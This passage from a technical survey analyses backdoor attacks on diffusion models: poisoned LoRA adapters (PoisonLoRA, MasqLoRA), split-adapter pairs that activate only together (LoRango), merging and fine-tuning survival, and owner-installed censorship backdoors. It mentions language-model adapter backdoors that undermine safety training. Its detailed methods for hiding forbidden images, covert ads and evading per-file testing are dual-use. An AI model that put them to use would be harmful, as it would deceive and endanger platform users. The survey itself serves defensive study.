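When this is zero, the layer treats the secret word exactly as the original adapter treats the forbidden word. A second term keeps the output for ordinary prompts b unchanged:

‖(W + s·D′)b − (W + s·D)b‖²

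A language model generates many variants of the forbidden and ordinary phrases, and the losses average over them. The edit needs no pictures because it only redirects a word to something the base model can already draw. It could not add content the base model has never learned.

The formula also indicates what rescaling should do. Suppose the edit is exact at scale factor s and the user chooses s′ instead. The layer's output for the secret word is then

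(1 − s′/s)·Wu + (s′/s)·Wf + s′·Df

At half the intended scale, the base model's part of this output lies halfway between the secret word's ordinary meaning and the forbidden word's. At 1.5 times the intended scale, it overshoots the forbidden word's meaning by half the distance between the two. The edit should therefore work best near the scale the attacker designed it for. On a new base model, the mismatch is E(u − f), which stays small if the two models are closely related.

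### Training for the worst small change

Both forms try to make the backdoor tolerate changes that the attacker can't predict. Instead of minimizing the loss L at the adapter's exact weights D, Chen and colleagues minimize the highest loss within a small distance ρ of them:

min over D of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(D + δ)

The method favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. For example, two versions of an adapter might both have a loss of 0.10. If a small change can raise the first version's loss to 2.0 but the second's only to 0.15, the method favours the second.

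Searching for the worst change at every training step would take too long. The program instead approximates it with a single step in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

δ ≈ ρ·g/‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the loss. It computes a second gradient at this worse point and uses that to update the original weights.

Chen and colleagues justify perturbing only the adapter by rewriting the changes a user might make. If the base model changes by δ_W and the scale factor by δ_s, then

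(W + δ_W) + (s + δ_s)·D = W + s·(D + δ), where δ = (δ_W + δ_s·D)/s

A user's changes are thus equivalent to a change in the adapter, so training against every δ of that size should cover them. This argument holds for the scale factor but is less convincing for base models, because δ_W can alter a matrix in any way, while small changes to B and A can produce only low-rank changes. The distance ρ must also be large enough to cover the differences between real community models.

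Chen and colleagues never test the rest of their method without this training, so their experiments do not isolate its effect. Their plain poisoning baseline produced the link, sexual images and bloody images at most 1% of the time even before rescaling or merging, so it provides no information about survival. MasqLoRA's object backdoors mostly survived stacking without such training. Flatness may help, but some of PoisonLoRA's resilience could come from a strongly learned trigger.

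### Laboratory results

Chen and colleagues poisoned copies of seven popular adapters from Civitai, using five for each kind of hidden content. They generated 500 images per setting with DreamShaper, a popular variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the range and average over the five adapters.

| Hidden content | Form | Success, trigger with activation word | Success, trigger alone |
|---|---|---|---|
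| Web link | Trained copy | 86.4–97.8% (93.4%) | 10.8–88.6% (60.8%) |
| Nike logo | Trained copy | 91.2–96.4% (92.7%) | 90.6–93.7% (91.7%) |
| Sexual images | Edited copy | 47.8–96.6% (81.1%) | 84.8–99.2% (88.9%) |
| Bloody images | Edited copy | 28.4–98.8% (75.4%) | 90.0–100% (97.0%) |

Success with the activation word matters more for the trained copies, because their victims use the adapter as advertised. Someone typing the secret trigger word into an edited copy wants only the forbidden picture, so success with the trigger alone matters more there.

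The logo was tied to a common word for sports clothing, so some logos would have appeared even without the poisoning. For prompts with that word, DreamShaper drew the logo in 13.8% of images without any adapter and in 4.4% to 11% with the original adapters. It did so far more often with the poisoned copies.

With some adapters, whether the link appeared depended heavily on the activation word. For one artist's style, it appeared in 97.8% of images when the prompt included the activation word and in 10.8% when it didn't, probably because the training captions all contained that word and the copy learned to respond to the combination. With the edited copies, adding the activation word could instead weaken the effect. The lowest rate for bloody images, 28.4%, came from adding the activation word of a black-and-white line-art adapter, a style in which blood may be hard to show.

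After subtracting the original adapter's own rate, false activation rates were 0% to 4% on neutral prompts and 0% to 6% on prompts that included the activation word. These figures are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each comes from 50 images, not 500. If a target appears in none of 50 images, its true rate could still be about 6%.

People who compared images from the original and poisoned adapters had no clear preference. Counting ties as half a win, the poisoned copy won between 40% and 60% of comparisons for each adapter, and about half on average. A user would have little reason to go back to the original.

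Chen and colleagues also compared PoisonLoRA with seven simpler attacks, none of which exceeded 7.4% for any content. The comparison probably overstates PoisonLoRA's advantage, because the baselines were trained on sets with 20% poisoned pictures, while PoisonLoRA's trained copies get a poisoned counterpart for every clean picture.

### Rank, sample count and cost

The link appeared in almost no images from copies trained at rank 4 and in over 95% at rank 32, after which success levelled off. This supports Lyu and colleagues' view that a low rank makes a backdoor harder to learn, though Chen and colleagues varied the rank only for their own method, not for simple poisoning. Chou and colleagues' rank-4 adapters could memorize a single target picture, but a rank-4 copy apparently cannot both imitate a style and learn when to add a link.

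Success also depended on the number of training pictures. The link's success rate rose from under 30% with five pictures to nearly 100% with 15, and the logo needed about 10 to 15. An appendix describes collecting 30 generated pictures per adapter, plus examples from its Civitai page, so "fewer than 20" may be the number the method needs rather than the number used in every experiment.

The two forms differ greatly in cost:

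| Task | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a copy | 17 seconds | 0.23 GB |
| Training an ordinary adapter | 293 seconds | 5.81 GB |
| Training a copy with the link | 997 seconds | 8.40 GB |
| Training a copy with the logo | 1,482 seconds | 8.67 GB |

Even the slowest attack took less than half an hour. Editing someone else's finished adapter takes even less work because the attacker never has to train one.

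### Survival under rescaling

Chen and colleagues tested scale factors from 0.5 to 1.5 and concluded that PoisonLoRA works across the range people typically use. Their results support this for values near or above 1, but not for lower values. The table shows the range across five adapters.

| Scale factor | Link | Logo | Sexual images | Bloody images | Link without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
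| 0.5 | 0% | 32–54% | 2–24% | 8–30% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 4–96% | 62–90% | 56–88% | 76–88% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 98–100% | 90–98% | 80–98% | 94–100% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 84–100% | 88–98% | 94–100% | 92–100% | 10–34% |
| 1.4 | 80–100% | 94–100% | 94–100% | 36–100% | 14–48% |

At a strength of 0.5, the link never appeared with any adapter, and at 0.8 it appeared in only 4% of images with two of them. The logo faded more gradually as strength was reduced. Someone who usually loads adapters at half strength would probably never see the link, but the advertised style would also be weaker.

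At higher values, the link also appeared when prompts didn't contain the trigger. The line-art adapter added it to 66% of such images at 1.5. Users would notice that quickly, and many would delete the adapter. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could enlarge the stored weights so that the backdoor still works at low settings. However, users who kept to the recommended setting would then be more likely to see the link without using the trigger.

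Bloody images became less common at high scale factors with three of the five adapters. At 1.5, the attack succeeded 6%, 12% and 36% of the time with these three, compared with 88% and 100% with the other two. This partly matches the algebra above, in which a high scale factor pushes the secret word past the forbidden one. But sexual images, which rely on the same kind of edit, remained common, so overshooting cannot be the whole explanation. A strong adapter distorts any picture, which may also have kept the classifier from detecting the blood.

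### Other base models and samplers

Chen and colleagues ran most of the remaining tests on the online generators of Civitai and the Chinese site Liblib, with 100 images per setting. The sites forbid sexual and bloody images, so these tests cover only the trained copies. They therefore did not test whether an edited copy works on another base model, though the algebra suggests it should work on a closely related one.

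The trained copies transferred well to other base models. On three from Civitai, the logo appeared in 94% to 99% of triggered images and the link in 94% to 100%. On four from Liblib, the logo appeared in 83% to 100% and the link in 87% to 93%. All seven models must have matrices of the same shapes as Stable Diffusion 1.5, or the adapters would not load. The results do not extend to SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX.

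Both backdoors were also tested with five samplers, the procedures that remove the estimated noise step by step. On Civitai, both succeeded every time with every sampler. On Liblib, the logo backdoor also succeeded every time, while the link backdoor's success rate ranged from 77% to 100% across samplers.

Chen and colleagues describe PoisonLoRA's false activation rate as near zero. This is accurate for the link at normal strength, which never appeared without its trigger in the sampler tests. It is not accurate for the logo:

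| Sampler | Logo without trigger, Civitai | Logo without trigger, Liblib |
|---|---|---|
| Euler a | 10% | 16% |
| LMS | 24% | 27% |
| DPM++ | 23% | 26% |
| DDIM | 9% | 12% |
| Heun | 8% | 19% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that some samplers make concepts more likely to bleed into each other. The prompts may also contribute. Every picture in the related user study showed a man playing soccer, and if the false activation test used similar prompts, they were close to the trigger's subject. The laboratory test, which used captions of everyday scenes, gave only 2% for the same adapter.

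A false activation rate of 24% would quickly expose a backdoor that produced bloody images. A logo on a football shirt looks normal, so many users might see it in a quarter of their pictures without suspecting anything. The extra appearances would benefit the advertiser, but they would also make the bias much easier to find for anyone who counted logos.

### Survival under merging

The laboratory merging test combined a poisoned oil-painting adapter with a clean adapter for cartoon-like portraits. The first column gives the clean adapter's weight relative to the poisoned one's.

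| Clean adapter's weight | Hidden content | Trigger alone | With poisoned adapter's activation word | With clean adapter's activation word | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | Link | 82.8% | 98.6% | 87.6% | 98.6% |
| 1 | Link | 76.0% | 97.6% | 74.0% | 97.0% |
| 1.5 | Link | 29.4% | 75.2% | 21.8% | 72.8% |
| 0.66 | Sexual images | 88.0% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 88.4% |
| 1 | Sexual images | 80.4% | 83.2% | 86.6% | 83.0% |
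| 1.5 | Sexual images | 46.4% | 48.4% | 53.2% | 50.2% |

When the clean adapter was given 1.5 times the poisoned adapter's weight, the link's success rate fell to 22% to 29% for prompts without the poisoned adapter's activation word, but was still 73% to 75% for prompts with it. The link therefore remains a serious risk to people who use the merged file for its oil-painting style, and a smaller one to those who want only the portraits.

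A second test simulated a chain of people who each merge the latest file with another clean adapter and pass it on. Both the link and the logo still appeared in 100% of triggered images after five merges, by Chen and colleagues' count. The five adapters they name seem to include the poisoned ones, so the true number of merges may be four. The logo's false activation rate was 14% after the third merge and 0% after the fourth and fifth. They suggest that merging may make the backdoor stealthier, but with 100 images and one sequence of adapters, the drop could also be due to the particular styles merged.

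The chain of merges probably did not dilute the backdoor, which would explain how the rate could be 100% after five merges but 22% after one. If every merge had averaged two adapters equally, the poisoned correction would have fallen to half strength after one merge and a sixteenth after four. But the link never appeared at half strength in the rescaling test. It appeared in up to 97.6% of images in the laboratory merge at equal weights, so the poisoned correction must have kept most of its strength there too.

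Chen and colleagues do not give a formula for merging. Their glossary calls it "weight interpolation", which usually means averaging, but the numbers fit much better with adding the corrections at full strength. If so, the five-merge test shows that the backdoor tolerates interference from other adapters, but not that it survives when each of five adapters gets a fifth of the weight. The rescaling results suggest that the link would then disappear.

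The chain is therefore weaker evidence for "virus-like" spread than the 100% figure suggests. A backdoor also doesn't copy itself, so it spreads only when people merge and upload the file.

An attacker can also do the merging. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoor adapter for language models once and merged it, without further training, into many adapters that improve performance on particular tasks. The merged adapters kept both the backdoor and the improved task performance, so an attacker can produce many poisoned adapters with little computation. The method failed when Chen and colleagues adapted it to image generators. Its success rate was 0% for the link, sexual images and bloody images, and 4.3% for the logo, which some clean adapters draw about as often.

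### Personalizing a backdoored checkpoint

The backdoor may instead be in the checkpoint, to which the user then adds a harmless personalization. Whether the backdoor survives depends first on which weights the user's method changes. Textual inversion changes no existing weights, so the backdoor stays intact. A LoRA adapter can mask the backdoor while loaded, but the checkpoint's weights stay frozen, so unloading the adapter fully restores the backdoor. Only retraining the network's weights, as DreamBooth does, can remove it.

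Even retraining may have little effect on the backdoor if the new captions don't contain the trigger. As with DreamBooth's side effects, training on one text mainly changes the model's response to similar texts, and a rare trigger has little in common with ordinary captions.

In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Dong and colleagues (2023) used the BadT2I attack to test whether a backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.4 survives further training. They trained the model to put a small landscape picture in the upper left corner of its output whenever a prompt began with an invisible character, then continued training it on ordinary captioned images. After 10,000 steps of this further training, more than twice as many as they had used to plant the backdoor, the mean squared error between that corner and the target picture was still only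 0.068.

Adding the trigger to the beginning of some training captions, while leaving the pictures normal, quickly removed the backdoor. Inserting the trigger at random positions made it fade more slowly. This agrees with the overlap argument, because the model unlearns the response only when training uses the trigger much as the attack did. To use this remedy, users would have to know the trigger, and they normally don't.

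Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *EvilEdit* on a backdoor made by editing W_K and W_V directly. Their method aligns a trigger phrase with a target word, much as PoisonLoRA's edit does, but changes the base model instead of an adapter. They made "beautiful cat" produce zebras in Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned the model on captioned Pokémon pictures, once by retraining the whole network and once with LoRA.

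The backdoor clearly survived full fine-tuning. The paper reports its success rate inconsistently, but on any reading most triggered pictures still showed a zebra. The introduction gives a rate of up to 90% after 1,500 steps, while the results section gives up to 80% after the same number. The accompanying plot runs to 15,000 steps, on a scale that starts at 70%, so "1,500" may be a typo.

Neither study tests the usual form of personalization, which is training on a few photographs of one subject. Zhai and colleagues used a large general collection, and the Pokémon captions have little to do with cats. Someone who trains DreamBooth on photographs of a cat would be fine-tuning the model on a concept much closer to the trigger "beautiful cat". That might weaken the backdoor more, though the short training run would limit the effect.

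Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, report that their backdoors keep a high success rate when users adapt the checkpoint further. They focus on a checkpoint that passes through several attackers, each of whom adds backdoors without knowing about the others'. With existing methods, these backdoors can interfere with one another, weakening earlier ones and spoiling ordinary pictures. To limit this, their method, Hydra, selects rare triggers that stay separate from one another. It reached about 95% success with eight attackers and 500 pairs of ordinary and target concepts.

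In *PersGuard*, Liu and colleagues warn that a user's personalization may weaken a backdoor, so they add a loss term when training the backdoor to preserve it. This suggests that backdoors don't automatically survive DreamBooth, at least when they have to respond to the user's own training images.

### Merging a backdoored checkpoint

Whole checkpoints are usually averaged, so dilution matters more for them than it apparently did in PoisonLoRA's chain. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiffSafeMerge*, tested this with diffusion models that generate pictures without a prompt. The trigger is therefore a pattern in the model's input instead of a word. Each model started from a common reference θ₀, and the merge gave each model's changes Δ half their weight:

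θ = θ₀ + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂

In 14 cases covering four attacks and two image collections, a backdoored model was merged with either a clean model or another backdoored one. The target never appeared after the merge in ten cases, and it appeared in only 0.2% of triggered images in another. The other three cases involved BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging, and kept success rates of 48% to 100%.

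Averaging therefore usually removed backdoors that were not designed to survive it. In one comparison, the model merged with the resistant attack still produced the target every time, but its FID on ordinary images was 429, far worse than the 46 to 49 of models merged with the other three attacks. A user who got such poor images would probably discard the merged model.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a safer way to merge models that doesn't require knowing the trigger. Their program removes one block of one model's changes at a time and measures how this alters the merged model's response to several artificial disturbances. It then reduces the weight of blocks that react unusually strongly and consistently, as long as the loss on clean images rises by no more than 2%. Afterwards, the target did not appear in any of the 14 cases. But the method needs a trusted copy of the common starting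 model, and two of the merged face generators had high FIDs of 186 and 340.

These results may not carry over exactly to backdoors triggered by words. If someone averages an EvilEdit checkpoint equally with its clean original, the trigger's keys and values are halfway between those for "beautiful cat" and "zebra", so the picture could show either animal or a mixture. Applying PoisonLoRA's edited copies at a scale factor of 0.5 is similar, and at that setting they produced forbidden images 2% to 30% of the time.

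## Pairs of adapters that act only when loaded together

MasqLoRA and PoisonLoRA put the whole backdoor in one adapter, so someone who knew the trigger could find it by testing that adapter alone. *LoRango*, which appeared in September 2026, describes an attack that testing adapters one at a time would miss. The attacker makes two adapters that are harmless alone and do their advertised jobs. Loading both triggers the backdoor, and the model then draws something the user didn't ask for, whatever the prompt.

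*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) showed the same principle in language models, where adapters that seem harmless alone can undermine a model's safety training when combined.

### Why the effects of two adapters need not add up

Loading two adapters adds their corrections to the weights, but their effects on the picture don't simply add, because each layer works on the output of the one before. For example, if a network has two layers that each multiply their input by 1, an input of 1 gives an output of 1. One adapter changes the first multiplier to 3, and another changes the second to 3. Either adapter alone raises the output from 1 to 3, an increase of 2. Together they raise it to 3 × 3 = 9, while adding their separate effects would give 5.

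*LoRango* measures the difference with

I = y(both) − y(first only) − y(second only) + y(neither)

where y is a numerical description of the picture, and all four pictures use the same prompt and starting noise. The last term is there because each single-adapter picture already includes what the base model contributes, so subtracting both removes that contribution twice. In the example, I is 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4. If the effects simply added, it would be 0.

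Ordinary adapters interact too. *Cached Multi-Lora Composition for Multi-Concept Image Generation* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that image quality falls as users combine more adapters. *Stylus* (Luo, Wong and colleagues, 2024) warns that combining adapters can override what the model had already learned and introduce unwanted biases. A large value of I is therefore not evidence of an attack. Someone who gets strange pictures from a backdoored pair may well assume that the adapters are incompatible.

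### A faint code and two cancelling paths

*LoRango* calls the two adapters the Signature and the Payload. The attacker starts from two ordinary adapters, which change the attention layers, and adds a small hidden correction to each. The hidden corrections are in the feed-forward layers, which process each location in the image separately. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, these layers compute a value and a gate for each of many channels and return

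value × GELU(gate)

GELU is the function GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below x. It returns large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns strongly negative ones into nearly 0, so the gate controls how much of the value gets through.

The Signature adds a faint pattern, α·c, to the numbers inside the network. The vector c has length 1 and serves as the pair's code, and α sets its strength. The Payload contains a matching vector w, called the reader, which turns the pattern into a shift of one gate:

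δ = w·(αc)

Each pair has its own code, and the codes are nearly orthogonal, so a Payload responds strongly to its own Signature and hardly at all to any other.

The Payload also contains two paths that would change the picture in opposite ways. The Signature's pattern shifts the gate of one path, while the gate of the other stays at a reference level b. Their combined effect is roughly

u·[GELU(b + δ) − GELU(b)]

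where u is the hidden change stored in the Payload. If the Signature is missing, δ is 0 and the paths cancel. If the Payload is missing, there is no u to release.

In a toy case with b = 0, the bracket is just GELU(δ). If a Signature from another pair shifts the gate by 0.02, the bracket equals 0.02 × 0.508, or about 0.01. If the matching Signature shifts it by 1, the bracket equals 1 × 0.841, or about 0.84. The Payload then applies about 84% of its hidden change with the matching Signature and about 1% with the other. Most of this contrast comes from the codes, which make the matching shift 50 times as large. GELU increases the ratio to about 83.

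The cancellation would fail if ordinary differences between pictures also changed the gate. *LoRango* avoids this by using the normalization step before each feed-forward layer. That step shifts its inputs so they sum to zero, then applies a fixed scaling and offset, so a suitably weighted sum of its outputs is the same for every picture.

The formula describes only one path in one layer. The actual attack repeats the arrangement in four to eight layers, because later steps can weaken a small change made in only one. The attacker then saves both adapters as ordinary LoRA files, and neither needs information about the other.

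### Matched pairs and single adapters

The main test used 3,000 images for each setting, with Gemini 2.5 Pro judging whether the target appeared.

| Adapters loaded | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Either original adapter, without the hidden part | 0% | 0% |
| Signature only | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Payload only | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Matched pair | 97.9% | 98.7% |

The pair clearly does something that neither adapter does alone, but a single adapter still occasionally produces the target. If each image is independent, someone who makes 25 images with just one of the adapters has a 51% to 69% chance of seeing the target at least once. The original adapters never produced it, so the judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain these cases.

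*LoRango* tested four kinds of hidden change on SDXL: replacing the subject, the style or the material, and breaking up the structure of the scene. Each succeeded in at least 98 of 100 images. A larger test combined these changes with six kinds of unsafe content, such as nudity and gore, using 1,000 images per combination. In 17 of the 24 combinations, at least 80% of images showed the unsafe content.

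The paper's CLIP score for the matched pair on ordinary prompts is hard to interpret. At 34.12, it is almost the same as the base model's 34.26. With a text trigger, an ordinary prompt is one that omits the trigger, but a matched pair's backdoor is active for every prompt once both adapters are loaded. If nearly every picture shows something the user didn't request, the pictures should fit their prompts less well.

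### Mismatched pairs and other adapters

*LoRango* tested whether a Payload responds only to its own partner by making four pairs and trying every wrong combination. The target appeared in 6 of 1,200 images, or 0.5%. With eight pairs, it appeared in none of 5,600 images, but the average pixel difference between a Signature's images and those of its original adapter roughly doubled, which made the hidden parts easier to notice.

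The 0.5% rate for mismatched pairs is hard to reconcile with the main test. Every mismatched pair includes a Payload, and a Payload alone produced the target in 3.4% of images on SDXL. The two tests probably used different criteria for success, so the true rate for mismatched pairs could be closer to 3%.

Most people who would load such a pair also use other adapters, so *LoRango* added as many as four unrelated ones to the pair. Each figure comes from 100 images.

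| Unrelated adapters | Subject | Style | Material | Scene structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 100% | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 99% | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| 4 | 99% | 87% | 95% | 95% |

The hidden style change was the most fragile, just as the style adapters were in MasqLoRA's stacking test. All four pairs also worked without retraining on RealVisXL, a community variant of SDXL, with success rates of 95% to 100%. Changing the scale factor, resolution, number of steps or strength of the prompt lowered the success rate to 81% at worst.

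In a small test on newer models, the attack succeeded in 19 of 20 images on SD3 and 16 of 20 on FLUX.1-schnell, where MasqLoRA had mostly failed. With so few images, the true rates could be anywhere from 75% to almost 100% on SD3 and from 56% to 94% on FLUX. Both models use a plain GELU in their feed-forward layers instead of the gated version, and *LoRango* doesn't explain how the design was adapted. New adapters were trained for these models, so the test doesn't show that a pair made for SDXL would work on them.

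### Testing the explanation

*LoRango* also removed parts of the cancellation to see what they contribute. One part suppresses unwanted signals inside the chosen layers, and the other suppresses their remaining effect on the picture. The last column gives the average pixel difference between pictures from a single backdoored adapter and those from the original adapter.

| Cancellation | Success, matched pair | Pixel difference, single adapter |
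|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 99% | 0.005 |
| Only inside the layers | 97% | 0.071 |
| Only on the picture | 66% | 0.005 |
| Neither | 51% | 0.114 |

Without the part that acts on the picture, the pair still works, but a single adapter changes its pictures 14 times as much. This is good evidence that cancellation makes the adapters look normal when loaded alone. The role of the other part is less clear. It is meant to keep a Payload inactive without its partner, but the test measured its effect only on matched pairs.

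A second test varied the number of layers that carry the hidden behaviour. The success rate was 99% with eight layers, 70% with four and 46% with one. *LoRango* also uses CLIP to measure how far the hidden part moves a picture toward a description of the target. The average movement was 0.085 with eight layers but only 0.001 with one. This makes the 46% figure suspicious, because one of the mismatched pairs had the same average movement and a success rate of 3%.

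Gemini's scoring may have been too lenient, or the column may count every picture that moved toward the target, however slightly. About half the pictures would move toward it by chance even if the hidden part had no effect. Either way, the success rates in the ablations are unreliable, especially the low ones.

The CLIP measure, which doesn't depend on Gemini's judgement, also gives evidence that pairing matters. In the test with four pairs, matched combinations moved pictures toward the target by 0.025 to 0.085 on average, and mismatched ones moved them by no more than 0.001 in either direction.

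### An earlier backdoor in two parts

Jiang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, had already split a backdoor between two files. They put one half in the text encoder and the other in the denoising network, since some developers download these from different sources. In one of their examples, a developer wants an encoder that handles anime terms and a network that produces images in the style of Midjourney.

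When a prompt contains a trigger, such as a brand name or a letter from another alphabet that looks like a Latin one, the altered encoder replaces one vector in its output with a fixed marker. Jiang and colleagues train the denoising network to draw the target when it receives this marker. They also train both the encoder and the network with a loss term that keeps them close to the original model on ordinary prompts, much like the imitation loss in PoisonLoRA. A normal encoder never produces the marker, and they expect a normal network to have no special response to it.

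They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with one preset picture as the target, and measured SSIM, a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images. SSIM was 0.94 to 0.95 with both halves, but 0.11 when they combined the altered network with a clean encoder. For a clean network with the altered encoder, they show only sample pictures. When the target was Van Gogh's style, about 94% of triggered images had that style.

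They also tied "electric car" to the Tesla logo, "dog" to bloody scenes and "doctor" to white men, with success rates of 94% to 98% over 100 images each. They don't report how often the clean model produces the same results. This matters most for the doctors, because an unmodified model may often draw white doctors anyway.

This backdoor needs a trigger in the prompt as well as both files, so a victim can use the complete model for a long time without noticing anything. *LoRango*'s pair is easier to notice because almost every picture is wrong once a user loads both adapters, and unloading either one fixes the problem. Few people would keep using a pair that replaces their subject, though they might overlook a small logo, which *LoRango* didn't test as a target.

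### Getting someone to load both adapters

The main practical limit on these attacks is that the same person has to choose both adapters, and how often people combine adapters varies greatly between services. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services*, analysed 68,195 records collected from an Alibaba image generator over 24 days in late 2024. Only 1,090 records (1.6%) included more than one adapter, which is 7.2% of the records with at least one.

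*SwiftDiffusion* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher shares in two image services for online retail, where 91% and 19.2% of requests used two adapters. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of 62 papers, found only one public production dataset with information on adapters, the one from Alibaba. None of these figures covers people who download adapters and run them on their own computers.

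Even among users who combine adapters, any particular pair is rare. In the Alibaba data, 274 adapters appeared at least ten times, which makes 37,401 possible pairs. Only 68 of these pairs appeared together repeatedly. (The paper gives the cut-off as three times in some places and five in others.)

A rough calculation gives an idea of the odds. The five most popular adapters in the data averaged about 4% of all uses each. Suppose an attacker owned two adapters that were this popular, and users picked adapters independently. The chance that someone who loads two adapters gets both of the attacker's would be

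2 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.32%

If 1.6% of requests load two adapters, the pair would come together about once in 20,000 requests.

However, users don't choose adapters independently, and an attacker could exploit that. In 85.8% of the requests with several adapters, every pair was one that people often combined. Backdoored copies of two adapters that people already combine would therefore be far more likely to be loaded together than copies of two unrelated popular ones. A creator can also recommend a companion adapter. Chen and colleagues note that users usually judge adapters by their preview images, descriptions and ratings, so many would probably follow the recommendation. But the attacker could not show honest previews of the pair, and the first users to try it would probably complain in the comments. Moderators could also see from the recommendation which two files to test.

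Users don't always choose which adapters to load. Luo and colleagues built Stylus, a program that searches 75,000 adapters for those closest to the whole prompt, then divides the prompt into topics, matches the adapters to them and loads a selection. *AutoLoRA* (2025) describes a newer program with the same purpose. With such a program, a prompt for a dog in the snow could load a dog adapter and a snow adapter that the user has never heard of. This makes it more plausible that both adapters of a backdoored pair are loaded together by accident, especially if the attacker writes descriptions that fit common topics. Stylus also lowers the weight of each adapter when it loads several for one topic, which might weaken the backdoor. Neither paper tests this kind of attack.

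The limit doesn't apply if the person who loads both adapters knows what the pair does. That person can use the second adapter like a secret word to generate forbidden images, and the platform may have approved both files after testing each one alone.

### The number of pairs

A collection of n adapters contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the collection roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

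| Collection | Adapters | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba data, 2024 | 874 | 381,501 |
| One of the retail services, 2024 | 6,908 | 23.9 million |
| Civitai, 2024, at least | 100,000 | 5.0 billion |
| Adapters trained through Civitai in one month | 868,069 | 377 billion |

The last figure comes from a Civitai engineer quoted on the website of Runpod, the cloud company that did the training. It counts adapters that users trained, many of which may never have become public.

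Li and colleagues found that SDXL without any adapters takes 2.9 seconds to generate one image on an H800, a fast data-centre processor. At that speed, one processor would need 67 days to make 20 test images for each of 100,000 adapters, and about 9,200 years to do the same for every pair. An attacker could in principle use more than two adapters, and the 874 adapters in the Alibaba data form 111 million groups of three.

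A platform could skip testing most of these pairs, because adapters for incompatible base models can't work together and few of the remaining pairs are popular. In the Alibaba data, testing the 68 frequent pairs would have taken about an hour of processor time and covered about 86% of the requests that loaded several adapters. It would have missed any pair that a creator began to promote after the test, or that only its owner ever loaded.

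## Backdoors that owners install to restrict use

The owner of a model can use backdoor techniques to stop other people from misusing it. For example, someone who shares an embedding of the Eiffel Tower can train it so that prompts about the tower on fire produce a red teapot instead of an image that could be used to spread a false report of a fire. Researchers have proposed similar restrictions for base models and LoRA adapters. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) tests comparable uses in language models, such as access control and proof of a model's identity.

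### Censored words in a shared embedding

The teapot example comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship*. They assume that the owner publishes an embedding on a site such as Civitai and has no control over it afterwards. Users run an unrestricted base model and can type anything, so a prompt filter wouldn't help. They also assume that users lack either the photographs or the skill to train their own embedding of the same subject.

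The owner trains the embedding v by minimizing

E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c(v))‖² + λ·Σᵢ E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, t, c(v, wᵢ))‖²

The first term is the usual textual inversion loss on pictures of the tower. In the second term, c(v, wᵢ) is the encoded caption that contains both the placeholder and a censored word wᵢ, while zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ comes from an unrelated picture, such as the teapot. The base model stays frozen, so the embedding alone has to make it generate the tower in most prompts and the teapot when the prompt contains a censored word. This is possible because the text encoder's output depends on the combination of words in the prompt.

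In the new-token attack by Huang and colleagues, the embedding is the trigger, so typing "beautiful car" produces the dog. Here the trigger is the placeholder together with a censored word. The placeholder alone produces the advertised tower, and "a house on fire" without the placeholder still produces a burning house.

Wu and colleagues asked people whether each picture matched its censored prompt, and defined the protection success rate as the share judged not to match. The table gives the results from *THEMIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper.

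| Censored content | Latent diffusion, ordinary embedding | Latent diffusion, protected | Stable Diffusion 2.1, ordinary embedding | Stable Diffusion 2.1, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, such as a landmark on fire | 3% | 99% | 25% | 98% |
| Sexual content | 8% | 100% | 47% | 97% |
| Illegal activity | 23% | 100% | 33% | 95% |
| Shocking content | 2% | 100% | 14% | 100% |

The 2023 paper reports the same rates as the first two columns but attributes them to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The older latent diffusion model more likely produced them, because the paper describes embeddings of 1,280 numbers and Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses 768.

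Ordinary embeddings also count as successful whenever the base model fails to draw what the prompt asks for. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, this happened in almost half the pictures for sexual prompts, so the 97% rate overstates what the protection adds there. A picture also counts as a success if it shows neither the teapot nor the forbidden content, so the rate is not an attack success rate.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method blocks some harmless requests, but they give no false activation rate. A single vector can also encode only a limited amount of information. When they censored three groups of words with a different target for each, some targets blended, and an elephant statue took the shape of the teapot. This blending is harmless because the target images don't need to be accurate, but longer lists of censored words also made pictures of the advertised subject less accurate.

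### A base model that resists personalization

Censoring an embedding does not protect people whose photographs are already public, because anyone can train a new embedding on those photographs. In *PersGuard*, Liu and colleagues therefore put the protection in the base model. In their scenario, an individual or a government agency asks a company to protect certain faces or copyrighted designs, and the company adds a backdoor to the model before releasing it.

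The backdoor should activate when someone personalizes the model on protected photographs. The personalized model might then draw Superman instead of the person in them. Other versions of the backdoor leave out the subject or add a warning mark to the picture. Personalization on any other photographs should overwrite the backdoor and work normally.

The company trains the model with three losses:

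L = L_behaviour + λ₁·L_prior + λ₂·L_retention

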